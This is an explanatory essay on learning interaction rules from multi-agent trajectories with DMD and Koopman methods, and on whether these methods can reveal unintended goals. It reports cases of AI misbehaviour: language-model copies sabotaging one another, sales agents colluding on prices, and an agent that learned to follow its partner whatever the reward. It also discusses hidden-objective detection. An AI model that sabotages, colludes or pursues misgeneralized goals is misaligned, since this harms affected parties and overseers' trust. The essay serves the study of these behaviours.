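# Learning interaction rules from multi-agent trajectories, and whether they reveal unintended goals

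## What is an interaction rule, and how does it differ from a goal?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that each act partly in response to the others. Examples include starlings in a flock, traders in a market, and AI programs working on the same codebase. An outsider can often record everything the agents do without knowing why they do it. The record of one agent is its trajectory, the sequence of its states over time. A state may be a position, a message or an action.

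Several methods fit a model of how agents respond to one another using only their trajectories. One is dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which researchers first developed to study fluids and which approximates a complicated moving system with a single matrix. A generalisation uses the Koopman operator to apply the same linear tools to nonlinear systems. Engineers hope to use such models to predict and steer swarms. A more ambitious use would be to infer from the fitted model what the agents are trying to achieve, and to detect when their designers did not intend it. That requires distinguishing several things that are easy to confuse when the only evidence is a recording.

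### Two agents on a line

Put agent A at position 0 on a line and agent B at position 10. At every step each agent moves a fifth of the way toward the other. The gap is 10, so A goes up by 2 and B comes down by 2. That leaves a gap of 6, a fifth of which is 1.2, and so on:

| Step | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 6.08 | 2.16 |

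The first three rows are enough to predict the fourth. The midpoint stays at 5 and the gap shrinks to 60% of its previous size each time, so the next values should be 3.92 and 6.08. This prediction is correct, and it requires no assumption about what either agent is responding to.

An interaction rule specifies how an agent's next move depends on the states of the other agents. Here, A's move is 0.2 times (B's position minus A's position), and B's is the same with the letters swapped. But the table would be identical if the agents ignored each other and each moved two-fifths of the way toward a marker at 5 on every step. A would still go from 0 to 2, then 3.2, then 3.92. The two explanations give different results only if someone intervenes, for instance by holding B at 10. A would then continue toward 10 (2, 3.6, 4.88 and so on) if it were following B, but would settle at 5 if it were heading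 for the marker.

This is a problem of identifiability, or whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Recordings that start from 0 and 10 would never separate the two accounts, even if there were a million of them. That requires a different kind of data, and one recording with B pinned in place would be enough.

A policy is an agent's full mapping from what it observes to what it does. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical version that assigns a probability to every action in every state. The interaction rule is one part of the policy. A's policy might also include stopping at walls, or staying put whenever B is more than 50 away, but a run on an empty line with a starting gap of 10 would show neither behavior.

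An objective is the quantity an agent acts to increase (a reward) or decrease (a cost). Unlike a rule, it specifies what the behaviour is for, so it gives some idea of how the policy would change if the world changed. Suppose movement takes ten times as much effort. A should now take smaller steps if it has been trading off closeness to B against the effort of getting there, but its steps won't change if it is a simple device with the one-fifth rule wired in. We can't tell from the rule alone which of these A is, and more than one cost would produce the same rule.

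An agent's objective is much harder to infer than its interaction rule, but Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) explain in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* why it is useful: if a system behaves as if it had a certain goal, an observer can make reasonable predictions about situations nobody has tested. The paper also gives an example where knowing the objective is not enough. An AI chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned how each affects a patient's blood pressure and outcome. It then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two models of the patients agree on all the training data but differ for these new patients. The first predicts success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, while the second predicts 40% and 80%. An AI that maximises good outcomes would choose treatment 1 if it had internalised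 the first model and treatment 0 if it had internalised the second, but its past behaviour would be the same either way. To predict what the AI will do in new situations, an observer therefore needs to know both its objective and what it believes about the world.

### A flock with a rule and no goal

Two agents on a line make a poor test for a method that is supposed to work on swarms. A standard alternative is the Vicsek model, a simulated flock that Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues introduced in 1995 in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. The agents are points in a square whose opposite edges join up, so that an agent leaving on the right comes back in on the left. All of them move at the same constant speed. At every step each agent takes the average heading of all agents within a radius r, itself included, and adds a random error:

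x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t)Δt

θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here x is an agent's position, v its velocity, θ its heading and ⟨θ⟩ᵣ the average heading within the radius. The error Δθ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise. The average is calculated from the sines and cosines of the headings, because 350° and 10° should average to 0° but their arithmetic mean is 180°.

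To measure order, Vicsek and colleagues added up the velocities of all the agents and divided the length of the sum by the length it would have if all the agents moved in the same direction. The measure is near 0 when headings are random and near 1 when they are aligned. When noise was low, sparse agents formed small groups that moved in different directions, while dense agents all ended up moving in one direction, although the rule favours no direction. At a density of 0.4 agents per unit of area, they estimated that this order disappears in a very large system once the noise η reaches about 2.9 (at 2π the headings would be completely random).

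The four notions are easy to tell apart in this model because its makers specified all of it. The trajectories are the positions and headings, the interaction rule is the averaging, and the policy is the averaging plus the constant speed. The program contains no objective. An observer could still predict each agent's movement quite well by describing it as trying to match its neighbours.

When agents do have objectives, what is best for one usually depends on what the others do. An agent's best response is a policy that achieves its objective as well as possible, given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. Suppose A and B each pick a spot on the line in advance, and each cares only about ending up where the other does. Both going to 3 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to 7. Someone who sees A walk to 3 might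 wrongly conclude that A likes 3, a mistake that would be hard to make about an agent on its own.

### Unintended goals, and two questions about them

An unintended goal is an objective that a system pursues but its designers did not mean it to have. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways such a goal can arise. In specification gaming, the designers specify a flawed reward and the system pursues it. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to do well during training.

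Their running example has two agents in it. One agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from episode to episode. During training it shares the space with an expert bot that already knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot closely, usually getting the order right on its first try. Shah and colleagues then swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too. It went on following while its negative rewards piled up, even though it could observe those rewards. (When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count that as a loss of capability. An unintended goal requires that the system still be good at something.)

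The agent's movements in the training episodes depend strongly on its partner's, and a good interaction model fitted to those episodes should show this. But an agent would follow the expert whether it wanted to visit the spheres in order or to follow its partner, so the rule is the same for both goals. Shah and colleagues allow for this in their definition. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and none of them needs to be represented inside the system.

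An auditor who worries about this could ask which objective the system has. Or the auditor could ask something narrower, namely whether the system's behaviour is consistent with the objective its designers intended. Brown and colleagues work on the narrower question, and compare their answer to a driving test. They define a policy as aligned if, from every state, the intended reward it can expect to collect falls short of the best achievable by no more than some tolerance ε:

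V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

where V\* is the value of the best policy and V^π that of the policy under test, both measured by the intended reward. The system's own reward function doesn't appear in the formula. That is convenient, since infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Anyone who sets out to find the system's one true reward from its behaviour has to deal with all of these. Brown and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a test of alignment can make do with a fixed number of queries, where learning the reward takes a number that grows logarithmically.

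The narrower question is also hard to answer. The auditor needs the intended objective in a form that can score behaviour, which is hard to write for an objective like "be a helpful colleague". A system that passes in one environment may also fail in another. The sphere-visiting agent, for example, does very well as long as its partner is an expert. Brown and colleagues prove that watching a policy in two environments can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of them, but the tester has to be able to construct those two for the purpose. A failure also doesn't show what the system was pursuing instead. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training language models to report their own hidden objectives, makes a similar distinction between detecting that a model has a misaligned objective and identifying that objective. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's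 internal activity, can help with detection but do not identify the objective.

### From trajectories to rule, and from rule to objective

Using interaction models to look for unintended goals takes two steps. The first is to infer an interaction rule from trajectories. The second is to infer an objective from that rule. This second step is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an objective from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal for it. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds.

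In *Swarm Modelling with Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, Hansen, Brunton and Song (2022) tried to extract interaction laws "from observations alone", using simulated Vicsek flocks. Their fitted model almost perfectly reproduced the five seconds of motion it was trained on, but its predictions past that point stayed accurate only for a while. In the noise-free flock with the smallest interaction radius, the error in the agents' headings passed their threshold of 0.1 after 1.3 seconds. Without noise, the true averaging rule would have predicted the headings correctly indefinitely, so the near-perfect reconstruction did not prove that the method had found the rule.

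Some AI agents have themselves made mistakes at the second step. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company told three copies of the same language model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model Anthropic tried quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them in return. A hostile agent would have interfered with their work, but so would a colleague with an incompatible assignment, which was the correct explanation at first.

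Interest in the proposal comes from how companies now use such systems. An agent of this kind is a language model inside software that lets it plan, act with tools, observe the result and repeat. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, write that organisations are deploying these agents rapidly, that the agents will increasingly interact across company boundaries, and that these interactions can themselves cause failures. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each maximising its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without any direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave simulated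 users a shared resource, such as a budget, in four settings. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. An auditor who examines the agents one at a time could miss these effects.

Teams of AI agents can be recorded in more detail than biologists can record a flock. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that took 28.7 hours to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed each action afterwards. Such a log is a set of trajectories, but its states are mostly text and code, so an auditor would have to turn them into numbers before fitting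 a matrix to them.

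## How does dynamic mode decomposition recover who influences whom?

When the agents' states are numbers, such as positions, an analyst can apply DMD to them directly. The analyst stacks all the agents' positions at one moment into a column, called a snapshot, and DMD finds the matrix that best maps each snapshot to the next.

### Fitting the two agents

Agents A and B, who each move a fifth of the way toward the other, start with the snapshots (0, 10), (2, 8) and (3.2, 6.8). Put all the snapshots except the last side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and all except the first as the columns of X′. DMD looks for a matrix M such that X′ = MX. (Papers on DMD usually write A for this matrix, which would be confusing next to an agent called A.) Each row of M holds the weights that turn the current positions into one agent's next position. For agent A, the weights a and b have to satisfy

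0a + 10b = 2

2a + 8b = 3.2

The first equation gives b = 0.2, and the second then gives a = 0.8. Agent B's weights follow in the same way:

| | A's position now | B's position now |
|---|---|---|
| A's next position | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B's next position | 0.2 | 0.8 |

These numbers are correct because moving a fifth of the way toward someone puts you at 0.8 times your old position plus 0.2 times theirs.

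The next step is to find the eigenvectors of M, which are the snapshots that M only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it does so. DMD's name for the eigenvectors is modes. One mode here is (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1: the mean position never changes. The other is (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.6: the gap shrinks to 60% of its size at every step. After k steps the positions are

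5 × (1, 1) − 5 × 0.6ᵏ × (1, −1)

and k = 3 gives (3.92, 6.08), as it should. In larger systems eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which describe oscillations.

Modes are useful for forecasting, but each involves the whole group, so finding who influences whom requires looking at the entries of M. If the agents are following each other, the 0.2 in A's row and B's column is B's pull on A. But two agents heading for a marker at 5 would produce the same M.

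### Too many snapshots, or too few

When there are more snapshots than agents, usually no matrix fits them all, and when there are fewer, infinitely many do. *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Tu, Rowley and colleagues, 2013) covers both cases by defining M = X′X⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If no matrix fits exactly, this choice minimises the sum of the squared errors. If many do, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. This is a sensible tie-break, but there is no reason to expect the true interaction rule to have the smallest entries.

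When data are plentiful, least squares handles noise well. Tu and colleagues simulated a single number that is halved and then given a large random shock at every step, and DMD estimated the factor as 0.55 instead of 0.5. They also prove that a perfect fit is possible exactly when the data are "linearly consistent", meaning that any weighted sum of snapshots that equals zero still equals zero one step later. For example, two identical snapshots can't have different successors. This condition holds automatically if no snapshot is a weighted sum of the others, which is typical of short recordings of large systems, and it can hold even if the system is nonlinear. So if a recording has fewer snapshots than measurements per snapshot, a perfect linear fit is very weak evidence that the system is linear, let alone that the matrix contains the real interactions.

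DMD calculates the pseudoinverse with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes X as UΣV\*. Each column of U is a pattern across the agents, the matching column of V shows how that pattern changes over time, and the matching number on the diagonal of Σ, its singular value, is the pattern's strength. An analyst keeps only the r strongest patterns and works with the r × r matrix U\*X′VΣ⁻¹. Its eigenvalues approximate those of M, and a further multiplication turns its eigenvectors into modes of the full system. This reduction makes DMD practical for fluids, where a snapshot may contain a million values but around ten patterns account for most of the motion. Dropping weak patterns also removes a good deal of noise.

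Truncation does more harm when the goal is to read influences off the matrix. The two patterns in the A and B example have strengths of 12.9 and 1.6. If we keep only the stronger one, B's weight in A's row rises from 0.2 to 0.28, while A's weight in B's row falls to 0.08. B now seems to influence A more than three times as strongly as A influences B, although the rule is symmetric. This happens only because B started farther from zero, so its position dominates the stronger pattern.

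DMD can also fail when the snapshots omit information needed to predict what happens next. Tu and colleagues consider a standing wave, a fixed pattern that swells and shrinks in place. Because there is only one pattern, DMD finds only one eigenvalue, a real number that can describe growth or decay but not this oscillation. The same height can come before a rise or a fall, so one snapshot isn't enough to predict the next. Appending the next snapshot to each one solves the problem because the data then also show the direction of change. DMD could fail in the same way if the snapshots omit an agent's velocity or its memory of an earlier message.

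### Separating a system from its inputs

In plain DMD everything that happens comes out of the current snapshot. Often something outside the system is also pushing on it. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, add a term for this:

x(k+1) = M x(k) + G u(k)

Here x(k) is the snapshot at step k, u(k) lists the inputs at that step (such as the number of vaccinations given in each region during an epidemic), and G describes how the inputs affect the state.

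Proctor and colleagues' simplest example has two numbers. The first would grow by half at every step, but a controller subtracts the number's current value each time, so it shrinks by half. Its recorded values are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Plain DMD would give an eigenvalue of 0.5, which would not show that the system is unstable without its controller. Proctor and colleagues first subtract the controller's known effect from the data, and recover the true factor of 1.5.

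They had to know G to do this. They also describe a version for when G is unknown, which stacks the inputs under the snapshots and solves for M and G together, but it could not have recovered the true weights here. The input is always exactly minus the first number, so any pair of weights in which the state's weight exceeds the input's by 0.5 fits the data equally well. The true pair, 1.5 for the state and 1 for the input, fits, but so does 0.5 and 0. Choosing the pair with the smallest entries would give 0.25 and −0.25. The same problem arises with agents that respond to one another, because their "inputs" are functions of states that are already in the recording.

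### The influence matrix

Hansen and colleagues adapted this method to swarms and named the result swarmDMD. They treat what an agent perceives as its control input. For every agent they make a list of measurements that might affect its movement, such as positions, velocities, headings and distances to other agents, and stack all the lists into one long column y. They then assume that M is the identity matrix, so that each agent would stay where it is if nothing acted on it:

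x(k+1) = x(k) + K y(k)

K is the influence matrix. To find it, we subtract each snapshot from the next to get a matrix of movements, S = X′ − X, and put the measurements y side by side in a matrix Y. The equation becomes S = KY, and the same method as before gives K ≈ SVΣ⁻¹U\*, where U, Σ and V now come from the truncated SVD of Y. We could instead add all the measurements to the snapshot and run ordinary DMD, but this would usually take more computation, and the model would have to predict every distance and heading as well as the positions.

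For agents A and B, with their positions as the measurements, K is M minus the identity:

| | A's position | B's position |
|---|---|---|
| A's movement | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| B's movement | 0.2 | −0.2 |

A's row multiplied by the positions is 0.2 times (B's position minus A's position), the interaction rule exactly.

The entry of K for agent i and measurement j is a sum over the patterns the analyst kept. Each term is how closely agent i's movements follow the pattern over time, multiplied by how large a part measurement j plays in the pattern and divided by the pattern's strength. Because of the division, a little noise in a weak pattern can have a large effect, which is another reason to truncate. An entry is large when an agent's movements and a measurement vary together in the recording, which can happen without either affecting the other. The formula therefore supports a weaker claim than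 that of Hansen and colleagues, who describe K as selecting the states, neighbours and moments that are "most influential" to an agent's change of position.

Because swarmDMD fixes M to the identity, an agent whose row in K is all zeros stands still. A Vicsek agent with no neighbours, however, keeps moving in a straight line at its usual speed. To reproduce that motion, K needs nonzero entries even for a solitary agent, although K is supposed to describe the influence of neighbours.

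The same goes for any private drive. Suppose A ignores B and walks upward by 2 at every step toward a destination, while B stands still at 10. The gaps before A's first three moves are 10, 8 and 6. If the gap is the only measurement in y, least squares fits the constant step of 2 as a multiple of the gap, and the best multiple is 0.24. An observer would conclude that B attracts A slightly more strongly than in the original example. Including A's own position and a constant among the measurements would let the model represent the private drive, but the analyst has to think of adding them beforehand.

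Surroundings can have a similar effect. Wang and Hikihara (2020), in *Two Dimensional Swarm Formation in Time-invariant External Potential*, used DMD to predict the paths of simulated agents travelling in formation over a curved landscape. The curvature changed the spacing between neighbours as they travelled, and Wang and Hikihara used those changes to measure the landscape. Fitting K to such paths with only the other agents' states in y would make the landscape's effect appear as influence between the agents.

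Hansen and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, closer to the Vicsek model, in which each agent first continues at its current velocity and K only adds a correction. It performed much worse. With an interaction radius of 0.25, its average heading error during training was 0.56 radians (32 degrees), compared with about 1 degree for the standard version. The two versions also used different measurements, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the changed equation.

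### How well swarmDMD predicts

The main experiments used 50 Vicsek agents moving at a speed of 0.03 per second, with interaction radii of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5. Hansen and colleagues trained on five seconds of motion in steps of 0.1 seconds and kept the eight strongest patterns. A further experiment simulated 1,000 agents in one-second steps. These agents were milling, or circling a common centre as some fish do. They had a limited field of view and could turn by at most 10 degrees per second. Before fitting, Hansen and colleagues picked 200 agents at random and interpolated their paths to steps of 0.1 seconds.

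The table gives the average errors during training, and the time after training until the error passed 0.1 (about 5.7 degrees for headings):

| Flock | Position error, training | Heading error, training (radians) | Position error passes 0.1 after | Heading error passes 0.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.05 | 0.00003 | 0.010 | 12.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Radius 0.25 | 0.00007 | 0.019 | 18.1 s | 1.6 s |
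| Radius 0.5 | 0.0000008 | 0.0002 | never | never |
| Milling | 0.00004 | 0.028 | 6.6 s | at once |
| Radius 0.05, noise | 0.00013 | 0.058 | 5.7 s | at once |
| Radius 0.25, noise | 0.00015 | 0.67 | 7.6 s | at once |
| Radius 0.5, noise | 0.00014 | 0.062 | never | 0.9 s |

(The 0.67 may be a misprint for 0.067, since the other two noisy flocks have errors of about 0.06.)

The training errors are tiny even compared with the 0.15 that an agent covers in five seconds. The long windows for position are less impressive given how slowly the agents move. An agent in the standard flocks takes 3.3 seconds to travel 0.1, so a model that predicted no movement would stay under the threshold for that long. Straight-line extrapolation would do better still and would have been a useful baseline, but the published comparison is only with the true simulation. Headings are a harder test in these flocks because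 the interaction rule acts on them directly. Heading predictions lasted less than two seconds in every flock except the noise-free one with the largest radius.

That flock may have been the easiest to predict because, with a large radius and no noise, agents quickly line up and then travel in parallel straight lines. A model needs very little information about who is following whom to continue those lines, so this kind of predictability doesn't help with finding influences.

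In the noisy flocks, each heading received a random error of up to 7.5 degrees in either direction at every step, so even someone who knew the true rule could not predict individual headings for long. The group as a whole was easier to predict. In the noise-free flock with radius 0.05, the error in polarisation, the measure of order that Vicsek and colleagues used, passed 0.1 after 3.7 seconds instead of 1.3. In the milling swarm it took 9 seconds, although predictions of individual headings were inaccurate from the start.

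Hansen and colleagues also restarted the model every half second from the agents' true positions and headings, including at times after the training period, and the error did not noticeably increase. This is evidence that the model does more than replay the training data. *SwarmDMD*, the abstract of an earlier conference talk by Hansen, Brunton and Song, described this kind of ability as prediction "from different initial conditions". But the restart experiment's starting points all lay on the path of the same simulated flock, so a flock that began in an unrelated arrangement would be a stronger test.

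### Does K contain the neighbours?

In a simulation, researchers can check directly whether K has captured the interactions, because the program determines which agents fall within each other's radius at every step. None of the five measures that Hansen and colleagues report tests this. Four are errors in position, heading, polarisation and angular momentum. The fifth, the "distribution of neighbours", measures where other agents tend to be around an average agent, not which of them affect its heading.

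There are three reasons to doubt that K would pass. First, it has far more weights than the data can determine. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so if y contains all their distances, each row of K has at least 1,225 weights to fit from only about 50 recorded steps. Second, keeping eight patterns narrows the choice of weights but forces every row of K to be a mixture of the same eight patterns, and 50 agents with different sets of neighbours would generally need more. Third, K stays fixed while the neighbours change as the agents move. The radius is 0.05, and an agent travels three times that distance during training.

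The choice of measurements is an even bigger problem. Vicsek agents align their headings, yet Hansen and colleagues got their best results with distances. If an entire flock were turned by 90 degrees, all the distances would stay the same, so a K that uses only distances would predict the same movements as before, while the real agents' movements would also turn by 90 degrees. Such a K therefore cannot be the Vicsek rule, even though it can describe one flock on one occasion very accurately.

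More data would expose this problem. DMD needs only pairs of consecutive snapshots, so an analyst can combine several runs. Tu and colleagues combined five runs of an experiment on the turbulent wake behind a plate and found a fourth frequency that a single run had not shown. For a 50-agent flock, an analyst would need at least 25 five-second runs to have as many steps as there are distances between agents. But if two of the runs differed only by a 90-degree rotation, the data would not be linearly consistent, and no K based on distances alone could fit both.

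The milling swarm data include only 200 of the 1,000 agents, chosen at random, which leaves out about four in five of the neighbours each agent was responding to. The five seconds of training data also contain only about six frames produced by the simulation, with interpolated positions in between. A good fit to this recording therefore mainly shows that the agents moved smoothly.

*Deterministic Frequency--Domain Inference of Network Topology and Hidden Components via Structure--Behavior Scaling* (2025), a study of network inference, provides an example of the missing test. It reconstructs who is connected to whom from the payoffs each member of a network receives over time, then compares the result with the true network link by link. In its tests on synthetic networks, the number of time points was 20 times the number of members. By that standard, a flock of 50 would need 1,000 time points,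 about 20 times as many as swarmDMD had. Even so, the paper attributes some errors on real-world networks to recordings that may have been too short to rule out nonexistent links.

Later work that cites or resembles swarmDMD has mostly pursued other questions. *Koopman Operators in Robot Learning* (2024), a survey of robotics research, mentions swarmDMD in one sentence as a way to learn local interactions, but doesn't report a test of K. *Fluid dynamics meet network science* (2025) applies DMD to networks that change over time, but the links are already part of the data. *Predicting Time Series of Networked Dynamical Systems without Knowing Topology* (2024) forecasts the states of a network's members when the links are unknown, but doesn't output a map of the links.

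Hansen and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding a penalty for nonzero entries in K so that each agent's row relies on as few measurements as possible. This would suit the Vicsek model, where most agents don't affect each other at any given moment. But while M remains the identity, the penalty would also apply to the entries that keep a solitary agent moving. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) avoids this conflict by using one function for how each member would change on its own and another for the effect of its neighbours, and applying the penalty only to the links.

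## What does the Koopman operator add when interactions are nonlinear?

A matrix can only multiply numbers by fixed weights and add up the results, and many interactions don't work that way. Suppose agent A halves its distance from 0 at every step. Agent B goes a fifth of the way back to 0 and then moves up by 0.3 times the square of A's position, so A pushes B upward from either side of 0. If a and b are the two positions, then

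a(t+1) = 0.5a(t)

b(t+1) = 0.8b(t) + 0.3a(t)²

Suppose we record a single step from each of four starting points: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). B moves to 1.1, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.5, respectively. Plain DMD gives B's row a weight of 0.8 for B and 0 for A, because any other weight for A that reduced the error when A was at 1 would increase it by more when A was at −1. Anyone who read influences from this matrix would conclude that A has no influence on B.

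The remedy is to treat a² as a third measurement. It also changes by a fixed factor, because halving a number quarters its square:

| | a now | b now | a² now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Next b | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Next a² | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

DMD recovers this whole table from the same four steps if the snapshots include a². The three measurements change linearly even though the system is still nonlinear.

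### Why the operator is linear

The Koopman operator extends this trick to every observable, meaning any function computed from the state of the system. Let F be the rule that carries each state x to the next. The operator, written 𝒦 here to keep it apart from the influence matrix K, turns an observable g into a new one, whose value now is the value g will have one step later:

(𝒦g)(x) = g(F(x))

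If g is B's position, for example, then 𝒦g is 0.8b + 0.3a². To see that 𝒦 is linear, take two observables g and h and two numbers c and d:

𝒦(cg + dh)(x) = cg(F(x)) + dh(F(x)) = c(𝒦g)(x) + d(𝒦h)(x)

The argument adds and scales measurements but never states, so it doesn't matter how nonlinear F is.

The difficulty is that there are infinitely many observables. Three were enough above because the next value of each is a weighted sum of the same three, which is unusual. If A's next position were 0.5a + 0.1a², the next value of a² would involve a³ and a⁴, their next values would involve still higher powers, and the list of observables needed would never end.

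### Extended DMD

In practice an analyst picks a finite list of observables, called a dictionary, and accepts some error. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, call the resulting method extended DMD. The analyst computes every observable in the dictionary for each snapshot and for the snapshot after it, then uses least squares to find the matrix that best carries the first set of values to the second. Plain DMD is the special case in which the dictionary contains only the coordinates themselves. (The distances in swarmDMD are nonlinear observables too, but that model uses them only as inputs and doesn't carry them forward.)

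The eigenvalues of the fitted matrix give timescales. Each eigenvalue μ is the factor by which the system multiplies some combination of observables at every step. If the snapshots are Δt apart, the rate is ln μ / Δt. The eigenvalues in the example are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, so the three combinations halve in about 3.1 steps, one step and half a step.

The last of these, 0.25, is 0.5² and describes A's approach to 0 as measured by a², so it isn't a separate process. Products of eigenvalues are generally eigenvalues too. Williams and colleagues give the example of a linear system with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, whose Koopman operator also has the eigenvalues 0.81, 0.72, 0.64 and so on. Counting timescales therefore tends to overstate the number of separate processes.

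Complex eigenvalues of the Koopman operator describe cycles. *Koopman Operator Applications in Signalized Traffic Systems* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) proposes using them to work out a traffic light's cycle length from the flow of vehicles alone. The method takes the oscillating eigenvalue μ with the largest real part and calculates the cycle length as 2πΔt / Im(ln μ), where Δt is the time between measurements. If measurements came every 10 seconds and the eigenvalue had an angle of 30 degrees in the complex plane, a full cycle would take 12 steps, or two minutes. This is useful to someone who has data from road sensors but no access to the light's controller, though it doesn't show which driver is responding to which.

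### What the dictionary decides

If the dictionary contains the constant 1 instead of a², B's row again fits the four recorded steps perfectly, but B now appears to drift upward by 0.3 at every step, independently of A. The two dictionaries lead to opposite conclusions about whether A influences B, and these data can't distinguish between them because a² was 1 at all four starting points. Starting A at other distances from 0 would show that the constant is wrong.

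However, more data can't make up for a missing observable. Williams and colleagues prove that as the number of randomly sampled snapshot pairs grows, extended DMD converges to the best approximation available within the dictionary. If the dictionary contains only a and b, and the starting points are spread evenly around 0, A's weight in B's row will still be 0 after a million steps. Williams and colleagues suggest families of functions that often work, such as polynomials, but call the best choice an open question. *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2026), which applies these tools to groups of language models, also notes that the convergence guarantees need infinite data and a rich dictionary.

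Rich dictionaries get large quickly. Fifty agents in a plane have 100 coordinates, and there are 176,850 products of up to three of them. In *Learning Deep Neural Network Representations for Koopman Operators of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Yeung, Kundu and Hodas (2017) trained a neural network to find a smaller set of observables. Their model of a simulated chemical oscillator made accurate predictions 100 steps ahead from a single time point. Learned observables can make influences harder to identify, though, because a single observable can mix the states of many agents. A large weight on such an observable isn't evidence of any particular agent's influence.

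### Recovering the links of a network

Anantharaman and Mauroy (2024), in *Koopman operator based identification of nonlinear networks*, keep each agent's observables separate and go after the influences directly. They assume that the state xᵢ of each agent, or node, changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σₖ Hᵢₖ(xₖ) + Σₖ Gᵢₖ(uₖ)

where Fᵢ is what node i would do on its own, Hᵢₖ is the effect of neighbour k, and Gᵢₖ is the effect of an outside input uₖ. Each of these is a weighted sum of functions the analyst has listed in advance, and the task is to find the weights.

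Ordinary extended DMD needs more snapshot pairs than there are functions. For a network of 400 nodes with four functions each, plus two inputs with two functions each, that means more than 1,604 pairs. Anantharaman and Mauroy's method needs far fewer because it first finds each node's neighbours and then ignores all other nodes. This assumes the network is sparse, meaning that each node has few neighbours. For a node with two neighbours in that network, the method has at most 16 functions to fit.

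The first step starts by estimating how fast every node is changing at each sample. Dividing the difference between two snapshots by the time between them gives a slightly wrong answer, because the rate changes in the meantime. For instance, a quantity that decays exponentially to 80% of its value in one second has a rate of ln 0.8, or −0.223 per second, while the simple difference gives −0.2. The general version of this logarithm is the logarithm of a Koopman matrix. To keep the matrix small, Anantharaman and Mauroy build it on the samples instead of the dictionary. It turns a function's values at all the sampled states into its values one interval later. They fit the matrix using bell-shaped functions centred on the data points. They also prove that, for very short intervals, the bell width that best predicts the next snapshots also best estimates the rates, so the analyst can choose a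 width without knowing the true rates.

Next they fit each node i's rate as a weighted sum of "node functions", each of which depends on one node only and averages zero over the range of possible states. The zero average separates the nodes' effects. If the states of nodes j and k vary independently, the average of f(xⱼ) × φ(xₖ), where f is node j's effect on the rate and φ is one of node k's functions, is the average of f times the average of φ, which is zero. Node j's effect therefore can't produce any weight on node k's functions. Adding up the absolute weights on k's functions gives a single number for the link from k to i, which is zero if k has no effect on i.

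Conversely, a zero weight rules out a link only if the node functions can detect the kind of coupling involved. If the coupling is x² and the only node function is x, the weight is zero despite the link, which is the same error that plain DMD produced for A and B. Adding x² − 1/3, which averages zero between −1 and 1, would reveal the link. Anantharaman and Mauroy list x and x² as node functions in their experiments, but over that range x² meets the theorem's conditions only after 1/3 is subtracted. With real data the weights are never exactly zero, so they penalise the total weight to shrink small weights and keep only links whose weights are above a threshold.

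The second step runs a separate extended DMD for each node, using that node's own functions and treating those of its apparent neighbours as inputs. Another matrix logarithm converts the result into rates, which give the weights in Fᵢ, Hᵢₖ and Gᵢₖ. So this method does show which nodes influence which others and what form each influence takes.

### How well it finds the links

Anantharaman and Mauroy first tested random networks in which each link's function was x, x² or x³. With 400 nodes, a link probability of 0.005 and noisy measurements, the error fell as they added data. The error stayed consistent as they increased the network size to 1,500 nodes, where the same link probability gives each node about 7.5 neighbours. They used only one or two samples per node (the text and a figure caption disagree on which). An earlier method that fits the whole dictionary at once did worse on larger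 networks.

In networks of 75 nodes, the map of links got worse as the networks became denser, with the link probability rising from 0.25 to 0.3 (about 22 neighbours per node at 0.3). Raising the number of samples from 250 to 350 partly made up for this.

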